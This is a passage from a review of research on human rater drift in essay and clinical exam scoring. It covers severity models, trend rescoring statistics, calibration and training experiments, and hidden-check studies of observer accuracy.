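Linking the periods cut the error by roughly 30%, but with two raters per essay, the remaining error was almost as large as the half-logit shift in the earlier example. The simulation also favored the linked model because Uto generated the data from that model. Real raters' severity may jump after a meeting or a change of rubric, and a model built for gradual change may be slower to detect a jump.

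The choice of prior matters most when data are sparse. When Uto used a prior that favored very little drift, the model underestimated real changes, while a prior that favored a lot of drift made stable raters appear to change. A finding that raters were stable may therefore partly reflect what the analyst expected, so analysts should report which prior they used.

Uto also collected real scores. Ten raters scored the same 134 student essays over four days, each in a different random order. Five others scored them with instructions to distort their scores. One became harsher each day, one became more lenient, one alternated between harsher and more lenient, and two overused certain scores. The model recovered all these patterns, and estimated that the severity of the rater who became harsher rose by about 2.6 logits over the four days.

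The ten ordinary raters had no such instructions, but the severity of two of them still shifted noticeably. Rater 4's severity estimates spanned about 1.0 logit and Rater 6's about 0.8, while the other eight raters stayed within about a third of a logit. Rater 4's σᵣ was slightly higher than that of the rater whom Uto had told to become more lenient. The estimates come from 33 or 34 essays a day, so some of the movement is probably noise. The setting was also unusually favorable because every rater scored every essay, which few working programs can do.

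### When the whole group moves

These models estimate differences between raters, so they can fail to detect a change that all raters share. If every rater became 0.5 logits more severe in March, and all the March essays came from new examinees, the scores would look the same as if the raters had not changed and the examinees were 0.5 logits less able. This is because adding 0.5 to every α in the equation has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 from every θ.

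Analysts have to choose a zero point for the scale. The Council of Europe analysis sets the average severity of the raters to zero. If a program refitted that model each month, average severity would be zero every month, and a harsher group of raters would make the examinees look weaker. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* presents a version that instead assumes that examinee ability is normally distributed. If a program fitted this version separately each month and assumed the same average ability each time, a weaker group of examinees would make the raters look harsher.

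A program needs a fixed reference outside the model, such as validity responses or trend rescoring, to detect a shift in the whole group's severity. Eckes recommends benchmark ratings when an analyst suspects the whole group is too harsh or too lenient. In Uto's experiment, the random order also linked the days, since one rater might read an essay on the first day and another on the fourth.

### Why trend rescoring needs the right sampling model

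In trend rescoring, the program chooses which old responses to rescore, and that choice can create the appearance of drift. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that this can make both exact agreement and the usual t-test, which compares the old and new averages, misleading.

The table gives a hypothetical example, on a three-point scale, of what happens when the original raters score the same items a second time without changing their standards.

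| Original score | Share of all responses | Rescored as 1 | Rescored as 2 | Rescored as 3 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 10% | 0% | +0.1 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 70% | 10% | −0.1 |
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 30% | 70% | −0.3 |

Across all responses, the gains and losses cancel out: 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0. Exact agreement is 82%. Suppose that next year the program rescores 100 responses from each score point, to make sure it has enough 3s, and its raters apply exactly the same standards. Agreement falls to 77%, and the average falls by 0.1 because the program has oversampled the 3s, which can go down but not up. An ordinary paired t-test would put the drop in the average at 3.7 standard errors, so the program would probably conclude, wrongly, that its raters had become more severe.

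The correct model for the 300 responses is product-multinomial, which treats the responses at each original score as a separate random sample. The program fixed the number of responses at each original score, so only the new scores within each group can vary. It is a mistake to use a multinomial model, which treats all 300 responses as a single random sample.

A simple fix is to weight each group by its share of the original responses, which brings the example back to 82% agreement and no change in the average. Donoghue and colleagues warn that this corrects the expected value of each statistic but not necessarily its sampling distribution, so the usual significance cutoffs may still be wrong.

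Chance-corrected statistics have the same problem. In the same example, kappa falls from 0.67 to 0.65 while QWK rises from 0.80 to 0.82, although the raters have not changed. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) shows that both statistics can rise or fall solely because of which responses a program selects. The odds ratio does not have this weakness, but it is unclear how best to use it on a scale with more than two points.

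McClellan and colleagues conclude that a program should compare rows of the table. For example, it should check whether today's raters give a 3 to responses that originally earned a 3 as often as the original raters did when they scored such responses twice. This requires double-scored responses from the original year. Donoghue and Sgammato found that only analyses that accounted for the selection of responses in this way were effective. Their combined tests, which pool evidence across score points, had good power to detect drift and produced slightly fewer false alarms than intended. NAEP's comparison of old and new agreement rates is vulnerable to the same problem unless its rescored responses match the original mix of scores or its analysts reweight them.

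### How long it takes to notice one rater's decline

Even with the right model, a program may have too few checks on each rater. Suppose a rater scores 200 items a day and one in 20 is a validity response, about the rate in ETS's fictitious writing program. That gives 10 checks a day. If the rater's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of one day's result is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 10) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points

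Over ten days the rater completes 100 checks, and the standard error falls to 4 points. A drop in accuracy to 70% would be less than one standard error for a single day but 2.5 standard errors for ten days. The next table shows the results when the program sets each cutoff to wrongly flag a rater with 80% accuracy only about 3% of the time.

| Days combined | Checks | Flag the rater at or below | Chance of flagging a rater at 70% |
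|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 correct | 15% |
| 5 | 50 | 34 correct | 43% |
| 10 | 100 | 72 correct | 70% |
| 20 | 200 | 149 correct | 93% |

A supervisor who acts on daily results will miss most real declines and wrongly flag some accurate raters. In a team of 40, a 3% false-alarm rate means about one wrongly flagged rater every day. Combining results from more days reduces both errors but delays the response. It also averages results from before and after a decline, so if a rater's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% halfway through a ten-day window, the expected result is 75%. Raising the share of validity responses to one in five would yield 100 checks in two and a half days, but raters would then spend a fifth of their time on responses that already have a score.

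A decline across the whole team is much easier to detect. Forty raters together complete 400 checks a day, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so a shared fall from 80% to 70% should be obvious within a day. This assumes that the checks use a wide variety of validity responses. If all 40 raters score the same ten, a couple of difficult ones could lower everyone's results at once.

### Correcting scores or retraining raters

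Once a model has estimated a rater's severity, a program can correct scores for it. The corrected score, called a fair score, is what the examinee would be expected to get from a rater of average severity. In the German test, one examinee's ratings averaged 4.33, which would round to level 4. The examinee had severe raters, and the fair score was 4.84, which rounds to 5, the top level.

The Council of Europe chapter favors this approach because training tends to make individual raters more consistent but leaves large differences in severity between them. On this view, a program should train raters to be consistent and then adjust their scores for each rater's severity. Adjustment can also correct scores already collected, which retraining cannot do. But it helps only if the adjusted scores are more accurate than the originals, which is not guaranteed.

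In *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, Yeates and McCray (2024) tested this with simulated clinical exams, in which medical students perform tasks at a series of stations. Examiners at different schools never see the same students, so the method links them by having them score some of the same videos. The many-facet model then adjusts each student's score for the severity of the examiner group. The table gives the results for 12 stations, with four videos per examiner and 80% of examiners taking part.

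| Difference in severity between schools (share of the scale) | Change in average error after correction | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2% | 49% |
| 5% | −17% | 59% |
| 10% | −44% | 75% |
| 20% | −71% | 92% |

When the schools did not differ, correction mostly added noise, especially when links were weak. With only two videos per examiner and half the examiners taking part, corrected scores had 22% more error than the originals. Yeates and McCray advise schools to keep the original scores and focus on training when the difference between schools is 5–10% of the scale, and to consider correction when it is 10–20%. At 5%, correction reduced the average error but made scores less accurate for about four students in ten, which would be hard to defend to those students.

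The simulation left out drift, so each correction used up-to-date information about the examiners. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied how well older severity estimates work, using ratings from four components of the clinical skills exam that was then part of US medical licensing. Estimates from one point in time could become substantially less useful over the following months, and in some cases the corrections became counterproductive after several months. Harik and colleagues suggest that how quickly the estimates become less useful may depend on the type of scale, so their result does not establish a time limit that applies generally.

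A severity correction can make scores worse if the rater drifts after it is estimated. Suppose a program estimates in January that a rater scores 0.5 points too low, and adds 0.5 to all of that rater's scores. If the rater scores only 0.2 points too low by June, the corrected scores are 0.3 points too high, which is a larger error than the original 0.2. The correction helps only while the rater's current severity is more than half of the estimated value, so it can do harm even when the rater still scores too low.

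A program that corrects scores therefore needs to keep estimating severity, preferably from the same batch of work that it is correcting. This makes correction better suited to large, stable differences between raters who share many items. Retraining makes more sense when a rater has misunderstood a rule that a trainer can explain, or when a rater is inconsistent, because no single adjustment can fix scores that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Successful retraining makes the old severity estimate obsolete, so the Council of Europe chapter suggests entering the person in the model as two raters, one before the retraining and one after.

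## Experiments on calibration and rater training

Retraining is worthwhile only if raters score better afterward and keep doing so. Ordinary scoring records are poor evidence of the effect of training, because programs train everyone and give extra training to raters who are already struggling. Experiments avoid this problem by giving similar raters different amounts or kinds of training and comparing their scores on the same work.

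### How often experienced raters need to calibrate

ETS asks testing programs for evidence on how often to give qualifying tests, and an ETS study by Wendler and colleagues provides some. They asked whether calibration affects accuracy on GRE essays, and whether raters become less accurate when they calibrate less often. "Calibration" here means scoring a qualifying set rather than attending a meeting. Forty-six experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays of one type, either opinions on an issue or critiques of an argument.

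The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. Wendler and colleagues concluded that GRE raters could probably calibrate less often than every day without losing accuracy. They also found signs that accuracy depends on the type of task, so a program with several tasks should probably check accuracy on each one before having raters calibrate less often.

The effect lasts at least three days of scoring, but the study does not show when it wears off. In *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018) examined the separate question of whether a break between sessions matters.

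Wendler and colleagues caution that the mix of scores in their essays may not have matched what raters see in ordinary work. Suppose raters match the consensus score on 80% of essays in the middle of the scale and 60% of those at the ends. Their accuracy would be 70% on a set split equally between the two, but 78% in ordinary work if nine essays in ten fall in the middle. This mismatch would not bias a comparison between raters who scored the same set. But if less frequent calibration reduced accuracy only on essays in the middle of the scale, a set with too few of them would understate the harm.

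The raters' experience could also explain their steady accuracy, since people who have used a rubric for years may score accurately whether or not they took a test that week. *Qualifying Readers for the Online Scoring Network*, an older ETS study, reports that training improved accuracy on "issue" essays and that many inexperienced readers became as accurate as experienced ones. Its own smaller experiment suggested that inexperienced readers could also learn to score "argument" essays accurately. Because new raters have more to learn, a calibration schedule that suits experienced raters may be too sparse for them.

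### Whether group discussion improves accuracy

A calibration meeting takes a whole group's time, so it matters whether discussion adds anything to studying the same anchor examples alone. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, tested this with a writing assessment for tenth-grade students in Georgia. He randomly assigned 66 raters to six groups of 11, three for each kind of training, and 62 finished. Raters in both conditions had matched expert scores 64.7% of the time on an earlier test.

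All raters studied the same 18 anchor essays and ten practice essays for each of four aspects of writing, with notes explaining the scores. Raters in the collaborative groups met to discuss the essays with a trainer and with one another. Self-paced raters worked alone, apart from two one-on-one meetings with a trainer. All raters then scored the same 50 essays on a five-point scale. Raczynski had chosen only essays to which at least three of four experts independently gave the same score.

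The table shows the share of scores that matched the experts' exactly, converted from the estimates in Raczynski's statistical model.

| Aspect of writing | Self-paced training | Collaborative training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 71% | 71% |
| Organization | 76% | 76% |
| Style | 73% | 74% |
| Conventions (grammar, usage and mechanics) | 71% | 75% |

The gap in conventions was barely statistically significant, and it stopped being significant when Raczynski added a measure of how much the experts had disagreed about each essay. He concluded that the two methods were equally effective. But the estimated gap hardly shrank, from 0.18 to 0.17 logits, while its standard error rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Discussion may therefore have helped a little with conventions.

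The study was also too small to establish that the methods are equivalent. Raczynski calculated that it had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference between them, but a 94% chance of detecting a large one. Even for ideas, where the two groups were almost identical, the results are compatible with discussion raising or lowering accuracy by about four percentage points. These calculations treat raters as independent, but each trained in a group with a particular trainer, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

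Raczynski had expected discussion to help most with essays that divided the experts, but the opposite happened for organization. Collaborative raters were slightly more accurate than self-paced raters when the experts were unanimous (83% against 80%) and slightly less accurate when the experts' scores differed by one point (66% against 69%). This pattern was barely significant and did not appear clearly in the other three aspects, so it may be due to chance.

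Most self-paced raters finished training in six hours, while collaborative training took nine. The extra three hours seem hard to justify if the only goal is accurate scores the next day. Everyone scored the 50 essays immediately after training, so the experiment would miss any later benefit, such as raters remembering a ruling better because they had argued about it. The experiment also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much either method improved accuracy.

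In *Re-training writing raters online* (2007), Knoch, Read and von Randow compared online and face-to-face retraining for raters of a university test that identifies students who need help with academic English. Eight raters retrained online at their own pace and eight retrained in person as a group, so the formats also differed in how much raters talked to each other. All 16 scored the same 70 essays before and after retraining.

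Both kinds of retraining brought the raters closer together in severity, and the online version may have worked slightly better. Afterward, the online group was perhaps a little more consistent and the face-to-face group a little more variable. With eight people in each group, these differences mean very little. Raczynski points out that Knoch, Read and von Randow did not assign raters at random or compare their scores with experts' scores. Raters who move closer together may be converging on the wrong standard, like the two generous raters who agreed perfectly in March.

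*The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face* (Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers, 2010) used consensus scores and a much larger sample. The researchers, who worked for the testing company Pearson, divided 120 experienced raters into three groups with similar backgrounds. One group trained and scored online from remote locations such as home, another trained and scored online at a scoring center, and the third trained face to face at a center. Each rater scored 400 essays on a four-point scale after training.

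Accuracy was almost identical across the three groups, at 57%, 58% and 57%. Training averaged 3.4 hours for the remote group and 4.75 hours for the online group at the center, but took 12 hours for the face-to-face group, which had to move at the pace of its slowest member. The groups were matched rather than randomly assigned, so hidden differences could have masked a small effect. Still, face-to-face training would need a large advantage to justify taking 2.5 to 3.5 times as long.

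In the same experiment, the qualifying test overstated how accurately raters would score later essays. In all three groups, 98% of raters reached 70% exact agreement on at least one of three ten-essay qualifying sets, a typical standard for working programs. Yet they matched fewer than 60% of the consensus scores on the 400 essays that followed. A rater who matches 57% of scores would have only about a two-thirds chance of passing at least one of three such sets, so either the qualifying essays were easier than the rest or the raters became less accurate after passing.

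### How long calibration lasts for clinical examiners

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of how to prepare examiners for tests in which they watch medical students perform a task, such as taking a history or examining a patient's legs. Almost all the studies used frame-of-reference training, usually with videos of students at different levels, so they offer little basis for comparing it with other methods. The review does not grade the studies' quality.

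Thirteen studies calibrated examiners on the task they were about to judge. The results were mixed even when scoring followed immediately. In one randomized trial, examiners who had trained on a video agreed more closely about students' surgical stitching than untrained examiners did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a pharmacy school, a 45-minute session narrowed but did not close the gap between the scores students received from examiners and from the actors playing patients. After a three-day program in Tanzania, raters often scored "excellent" performances as average.

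Studies with a longer interval between training and scoring had no more consistent results. Weitz and colleagues tested 21 physicians in 2014, some of whom had attended a 90-minute workshop four days before scoring. The workshop had no measurable effect on accuracy, but the physicians who attended scored more harshly than those who had not.

An experiment by Newble, Hoare and Sheldrake in 1980 had an even longer gap. Eighteen examiners used checklists to score videos of students examining the nerves and muscles of the legs, and the researchers then divided them into three groups. One received no training. Another had a 30-minute session on the marking criteria and what counted as an adequate performance. The third had the same session plus two hours of analyzing and discussing a simulated performance. Two months later, all eighteen rescored the videos, and training had not significantly improved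 agreement between examiners.

Thampy and colleagues suggest that an early benefit may have faded in those two months. But the examiners did not score anything right after training, so the training may never have worked. With only 18 people in three groups, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest improvement.

The review counts two studies as showing sustained gains after one month, but only one of them tests this. In the other, Lin and colleagues' study of nine dental examiners, the month was the training period, with a session each week, and the examiners rescored the same two videos at the end. The review also reports this study's result inconsistently, as a statistically significant rise in agreement in its table of studies but as no significant improvement in its discussion of how long training should last.

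The better evidence comes from Watari and colleagues, who studied 36 physical therapists in 2023. Everyone scored three videos at the start. One group then had two 90-minute online discussions of those videos, while the control group only received an explanation of the rubric. Both groups scored three different videos after the training and again one month later. The trained group was more accurate than the control group both times, but training did not help people who were already accurate at the start.

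The studies used different tasks, examiners, training and measures, any of which could explain why calibration failed at four days, worked at one month and failed again at two. The results therefore don't show how calibration changes over time. To measure how long it lasts, an experiment needs an untrained group and tests right after training and again later, all with new work and consensus scores. Watari and colleagues came close to this, but with 36 people and only three performances at each test. None of the other studies in the review that report an interval followed examiners for more than two months. Raters in experiments also usually know that someone will check their work, which may make them more careful than on an ordinary day.

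More training was not reliably better either. In one study, a one-hour session brought most examiners close to the target score, while in another, three three-hour workshops led to more variable marking. Spreading the training out may help. *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability* (Yeates, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial by Kogan and colleagues in which six hours of training over three months moderately reduced differences between assessors. Thampy and colleagues found no study of refresher training, even though many institutions require it.

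More often, trained examiners became harsher. In a 2008 British study, trained assessors gave lower marks than untrained ones, and in another study trained examiners failed more students. Without consensus scores, we can't tell whether the training corrected lenient examiners or made accurate ones too severe. Either way, if only some examiners attend the training, a student's result will depend partly on whether their examiner attended.

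### Borderline performances

In the largest trial in the review, Yeates, Edwards and colleagues randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools to a calibration group or a control group. The calibration group scored videos of an excellent student and a borderline student discussing asthma treatment with a patient. After each video, they saw the score an expert panel had agreed on and the reasons for it. A ten-minute group discussion followed, and the whole procedure took about 35 minutes. Both groups then scored two new students, one good and one borderline, out of 27 points on the same task.

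Calibration did not significantly reduce the overall differences between examiners. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in variability, so it could have missed a smaller one. But two planned secondary analyses found benefits in how examiners scored the borderline student. Among examiners whose earlier scores were far from the group average, those in the calibration group typically scored this student 3.0 points away from the average, compared with 4.7 points in the control group.

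Calibrated examiners were also more likely to fail the borderline student, whom the panel had judged to be just below the passing standard. Their odds of doing so were 2.1 times those of the control group (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.21). If half of the control group had failed the student, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the calibrated examiners did, and its confidence interval would correspond to a range of 52% to 81%.

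Based on such results, Thampy and colleagues suggest that calibration may be most useful near the line between passing and failing. This is plausible because examiners make more mistakes there, which leaves more for training to improve. In a study by Byrne and colleagues, 80 examiners judged excellent performances more accurately than borderline ones.

However, the suggestion relies heavily on secondary results from one trial, which used a single task and tested examiners minutes after calibration. In three of the four aspects of writing, Raczynski's raters were less accurate on essays the experts disagreed about, and group discussion did not clearly help them. But his experiment compared two kinds of training, so both may have helped with those essays.

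Programs could vary their anchor examples to test whether practice on difficult cases improves accuracy or merely exposes raters to more disagreement. Only a quarter to a third of the anchor essays in Raczynski's training had caused any disagreement among the experts. He proposes training groups of raters on different proportions of clear and ambiguous essays, then having them all score a mixed set.

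### Same scores or shared reasoning

All these experiments need a definition of success, and Thampy and colleagues argue that the field has not settled on one. If every performance has a correct score, differences between examiners are errors and calibration should make their scores converge. But if experts can reasonably value different things in a performance, calibration should instead give examiners a shared way of reasoning, so that they consider the same evidence and can defend their conclusions, even if their scores still differ somewhat.

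Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* that the first view dominates in clinical exams because these exams are meant to rank or measure candidates on comparable tasks. A student who fails has good reason to object if another examiner would have passed the same performance. Convergence is also much easier to measure than reasoning.

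Either of the two goals can be met without the other. Suppose two examiners both give the asthma student 15 out of 27. One took off points because the student explained the inhaler badly, and the other because the student ignored the patient's worries. An experiment that compares only their scores would show perfect agreement. But when the next student explains the inhaler well and ignores the patient's worries, their scores will differ. Another pair might notice the same strengths and faults but weigh them differently, and their different scores would count as a failure in the experiment.

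The scores that raters are meant to converge on can hide disagreement among experts. The asthma trial took its agreed scores from a panel of 11 senior doctors, who discussed the performances before giving their final scores. The agreed score for the borderline student in the test was 15, but the panel's scores ranged from 10 to 21. An examiner who gave that student 19 would be four points from the agreed score but still within the panel's range.

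Edwards and colleagues interviewed 16 examiners who had scored videos and seen a panel's scores and reasons. Some adjusted their standards, while others dismissed the panel's score, especially if they found the reasons unconvincing. Examiners who knew the score before watching also seemed to give the performance less thought. These interviews support having raters score independently before they see the agreed score. They also suggest that examiners are more likely to change their minds when they see written reasons than when they see only a number.

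The right goal may depend on the task. Examiners can use a checklist to record whether a student tested a reflex, but not to judge how much warmth a frightened patient needs. Thampy and colleagues cite a study by Koo and colleagues in which training improved accuracy for a physical examination but not for communication tasks. For communication, pushing examiners toward one score may suppress differences that reflect legitimate professional judgment. It may also correct examiners who are wrong, and the two effects cannot be distinguished from scores alone.

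Homer and Ababei (2026), in *Evidencing improvement in examiner calibration in OSCEs*, studied an exam for doctors from abroad who want to work in Britain's National Health Service. They compared the tasks on which examiners were most and least closely calibrated, and found little evidence that the type of task affected calibration. The better-calibrated tasks were typically newer and had more detailed and relevant scoring guidance. The comparison was observational, and examiner training had also improved, so the guidance may not fully explain the better calibration. Still, some programs might gain more from rewriting a vague rubric than from holding another calibration meeting.

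## Experiments with hidden reliability checks

Organizations that rely on experiments and qualifying tests assume that people work just as accurately when they think nobody is checking. Psychologists who studied families and classrooms used to assume this too. They trained observers to record behavior in categories, tested them, and then often let them work alone, partly to save money. In the early 1970s, researchers began to test the assumption by telling observers that nobody would check their records, or that checks would happen only on certain days, and then secretly checking their work throughout.

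### The first hidden checks

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, compared observers' accuracy when they knew about the checks and when they believed nobody could check them. Every observer was markedly less accurate in the second condition. Taplin and Reid report an average drop of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks. Reid's observers had trained for a median of only six hours on a code with 33 categories, so their inexperience and the code's complexity could explain much of the drop.

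A second experiment makes that explanation less convincing. The observers in Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues' *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973) used only nine categories and had at least three months of training and experience. According to Taplin and Reid, these observers' agreement fell even further than that of Reid's observers.

The largest fall in reliability comes from a pilot study with only two observers. In *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, Reid and DeMaster (1972) trained two students for three weeks to record how preschool children played, until they agreed on at least 80% of entries three days in a row. They then told the students that they would be watching different children from then on. In fact, both students watched the same child at the same time for the last 15 minutes of each session. Their agreement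 was 82% on the last day of training and 27% the next day, and it stayed between 23% and 42% for the following nine days. These figures measure the students' agreement with each other, not with a standard. Because they come from one pair, they show how far agreement can fall but not how far it typically does.

### Three kinds of instruction

Taplin and Reid asked whether observers would stay accurate if they expected checks. Eighteen undergraduates, all women, came to a laboratory once a day for twelve days. Each day they watched a new five-minute segment of a video of three mothers and their children, and coded the behavior of five people in it. Six other students failed to learn the code and dropped out.

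The first four or five sessions were training. For the first two people, the experimenter stopped the tape at difficult passages and discussed them with the observer. She coded the other three alone and received an accuracy score immediately afterward. Training ended once she had averaged at least 70% agreement with the standard codings for two days in a row.

She then heard that she was collecting real data from segments that nobody else would code. What she heard about checks depended on her group, to which the experimenters had assigned her at random:

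- The six observers in the no-check group expected no further checks.
- The random-check group expected the experimenter to check about 20% of their sheets, chosen at random, after the study.
- The spot-check group expected checks only in sessions announced beforehand. These were the third and sixth sessions of data collection, when they wrote "to be checked" on every sheet.

The experimenters actually compared everyone's work with the standard codings in every session.

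| Session | Average agreement with the standard | Range across observers |
|---|---|---|
| Training, second-to-last day | 78% | 72–87% |
| Training, last day | 81% | 71–94% |
| Data collection 1 | 65% | 42–75% |
| Data collection 2 | 67% | 47–79% |
| Data collection 3 (spot check for one group) | 71% | 54–89% |
| Data collection 4 | 68% | 47–81% |
| Data collection 5 | 57% | 41–68% |
| Data collection 6 (spot check for one group) | 65% | 46–86% |
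| Data collection 7 | 61% | 46–74% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points as soon as training ended, even though the experimenter was still in the room running the tape. It fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not significant. Expecting random checks did not prevent the fall, though with six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

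The spot-check group was more accurate on its two announced days than just before and after them, while the other groups showed no significant change on those days. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the tests were one-tailed and an overall test found no significant difference in how the three groups' scores changed across sessions. Reid and DeMaster had seen the same pattern in two other pairs of students, who agreed on 76% and 72% of entries on announced days and 57% to 66% on ordinary ones.

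Those four students were taking a psychology course, and on the seventh day of hidden checks the lecturer happened to describe Reid's earlier study, including its deception. Reid and DeMaster report that the students looked surprised. That afternoon their agreement rose almost to the level required in training, but it dropped again the next day.

### Why accuracy fell all at once

Taplin and Reid describe the change as an abrupt drop followed by a fairly stable level. Accuracy averaged 65% over the seven days of data collection, the same as on the first day. It was somewhat lower over the last three days than over the first four (61% against 68%), so there may also have been a slow decline, but it was small compared with the overnight drop.

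Reduced effort explains this shape better than forgetting, which fits it poorly. The observers used the code every day, and people who are forgetting something usually get worse gradually. If the spot-check observers had forgotten the rules, an announcement would not have helped them remember. During the hidden checks in Romanczyk and colleagues' experiment, observers consistently recorded less disruptive behavior than their two assessors did, as one would expect if the observers were paying less attention and missing things.

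Harder material may also have lowered accuracy. Taplin and Reid measured the complexity of each segment by dividing the number of different codes it required by the total number of entries. Accuracy was lower on more complex segments (r = −0.52), so complexity could account for about a quarter of the variation in scores. All the observers watched the segments in the order of filming and finished training at about the same point in the tape. If the mothers and children behaved in more complex ways after that point, accuracy would have fallen even among observers who were trying just as hard. Taplin and Reid did not separate this explanation from reduced effort.

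Some observers may never have learned the code properly. Training ended once an observer's scores were high enough, but scores vary from day to day, so some may have passed by chance. Suppose an observer's true average is 68%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. She would reach 70% on about 37% of days, and her average score on those days would be about 74%. If training ended after two such days, her score would probably fall by about 6 points the next day, even though her skill had not changed. The effect was probably smaller in this experiment, because the average on the last day of training was well above 70%.

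An experiment that varies only whether observers know about a check avoids most of these problems. Wildman (1974), *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, came close to this design. Sixteen undergraduates coded nursery-school videos for six days after training. Each session had four ten-minute blocks in random order, two with an announced check and two with a hidden one. Agreement averaged 68% in the announced blocks and 64% in the hidden ones. The difference was statistically significant but far smaller than the falls of 16 and 25 points.

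This suggests that knowing about a check explains only part of the larger falls, and that the end of training, easier training material and lucky scores explain some of the rest. But Wildman's design could also underestimate the effect, because two announced checks in the same session may have kept students alert during the other blocks. Observers who work alone for weeks have no such reminders.

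Taplin and Reid suggest training observers well past the required level, so that they still meet it after the drop. If the minimum is 70%, a 16-point drop would mean training them to 86%, and a 25-point drop to 95%. They also suggest that measures of training performance should account for the complexity of the material. The essay raters who passed a qualifying test at 70% and then matched fewer than 60% of consensus scores may have needed a harder test more than closer supervision.

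### Consensual drift

People who work together can develop shared rules that differ from the written ones, which researchers call consensual drift. Their agreement stays high or even rises, as with the two generous raters in March.

Wildman's observers, for example, used a code that counts a deliberate cough as a disruptive vocalization but excludes an automatic one. Suppose one pair of observers comes to treat every cough as deliberate, and another pair treats every cough as automatic. If a child coughs in ten intervals, the first pair records ten disruptions and the second records none, even though the partners within each pair agree perfectly.

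*Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment* (Kazdin, 1977) lists drift among several things that can make agreement between observers misleading. The others include complicated codes, observers' expectations, the feedback they receive and their reaction to being checked.

*The effects of feedback on observer reliability* reports the most direct experiment on how feedback can produce consensual drift. Observers worked in pairs. Pairs who were told how well they agreed with each other and with standard codings improved on both measures. Pairs who were told only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more with each other but less with the standard. Pairs who received no feedback got worse on both measures. A supervisor who shows raters only their agreement rates with each other may therefore be training them to copy each other's mistakes.

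Wildman also found signs that pairs used private rules. Partners agreed with each other 70% of the time but with members of other pairs only 62% of the time, even though the pairs had trained in groups and could discuss the categories together. This is weaker evidence of drift, because the gap did not grow significantly over the six days. The pairs may have formed their own rules during training and kept them.

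Half of Wildman's pairs had trained with a graduate student who answered their questions, and the other half had worked out the code for themselves. Average agreement was 66% in both groups, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behavior. The agreement figures alone did not show that the two groups were applying the code differently. Wildman advises observers to take their questions to one trainer instead of to each other.

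Observers can also adjust their standards quickly to suit whoever is checking. Romanczyk and colleagues had two assessors measure agreement at the same time, each using a slightly different version of the code. When observers knew which assessor would check them, they agreed more with that assessor than with the other. They had apparently learned both versions and used the one that would earn a better score.

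Something similar may explain an odd result in Taplin and Reid's experiment. A professor and two graduate students each trained a third of the observers, and the professor's trainees were less accurate throughout. Taplin and Reid wondered whether the professor, who had run the first study of observer drift, had conveyed an expectation that accuracy would fall. A simpler possibility is that the graduate students had prepared the standard codings, so their trainees may have learned the same reading that the experiment later counted as correct.

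In *Observer reliability as a function of circumstances of assessment*, Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977) studied several of these influences together. Twelve observers in three groups of four coded classroom videos for 22 days. Agreement was considerably higher when observers knew when and by whom they would be checked, when no one was present to prevent cheating, and when the researchers compared observers within a group instead of across groups. Many studies at the time used an announced check between two colleagues, which combines at least two of these three conditions.

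High agreement within groups of observers can hide differences between the groups that are large enough to change a study's conclusions. Wildman quotes O'Leary and Kent, who found such differences "sufficient to distort treatment effects" if each group had watched a different treatment. The differences also changed over time, so no fixed correction could remove them. Severity corrections for essay raters have the same weakness.

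### Observers who did not decline

In Oregon, Fagot and Hagan (1986), in *Coding of interactions*, tried to prevent a fall in agreement. Eight people trained for 150 hours to code young children's interactions using automated data collectors. Afterward they met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases, receive feedback and refine the procedures. Agreement was high throughout and showed no decline in later hidden checks compared with announced ones.

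The fall is therefore not inevitable, even with a complex code. But Fagot and Hagan changed several things at once and had no comparison group, so their study cannot show which changes mattered. Their observers trained about 25 times as long as Reid's, but longer preparation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Romanczyk and colleagues' observers had months of experience and still agreed much less when they did not know about the checks. The weekly meetings may have helped by keeping observers motivated or by settling difficult cases before they made up their own rules. But the result concerns agreement, which would have stayed high even if the eight observers had drifted together.

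### How far the student experiments generalize

These experiments were small, and many of the researchers worked together. Reid took part in four of them, including the feedback experiment. Kent took part in two and advised Wildman on the design of a third. The studies therefore support one another less than the same number of unrelated studies would.

Most of the observers were students with little at stake. Taplin and Reid paid theirs $1.50 an hour for twelve days, and Wildman's were fulfilling a course requirement. Professional raters might try harder because they could lose their jobs, but they might also be more bored after scoring thousands of essays. *Field evaluation of observer bias under overt and covert monitoring* (Skindrud, 1973) recruited seven mature women to observe families at home, but it tested whether knowing a family's history biased their records. It found no sign of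 large bias, though with only seven observers it is weak evidence even on that question.

The task also matters, because an observer who looks away for a moment misses whatever the child does, while an essay rater can reread a paragraph. Inattention would probably show up differently in essay scoring, perhaps as skimming or too many middling scores, so there is no good reason to expect the same 16-point fall.

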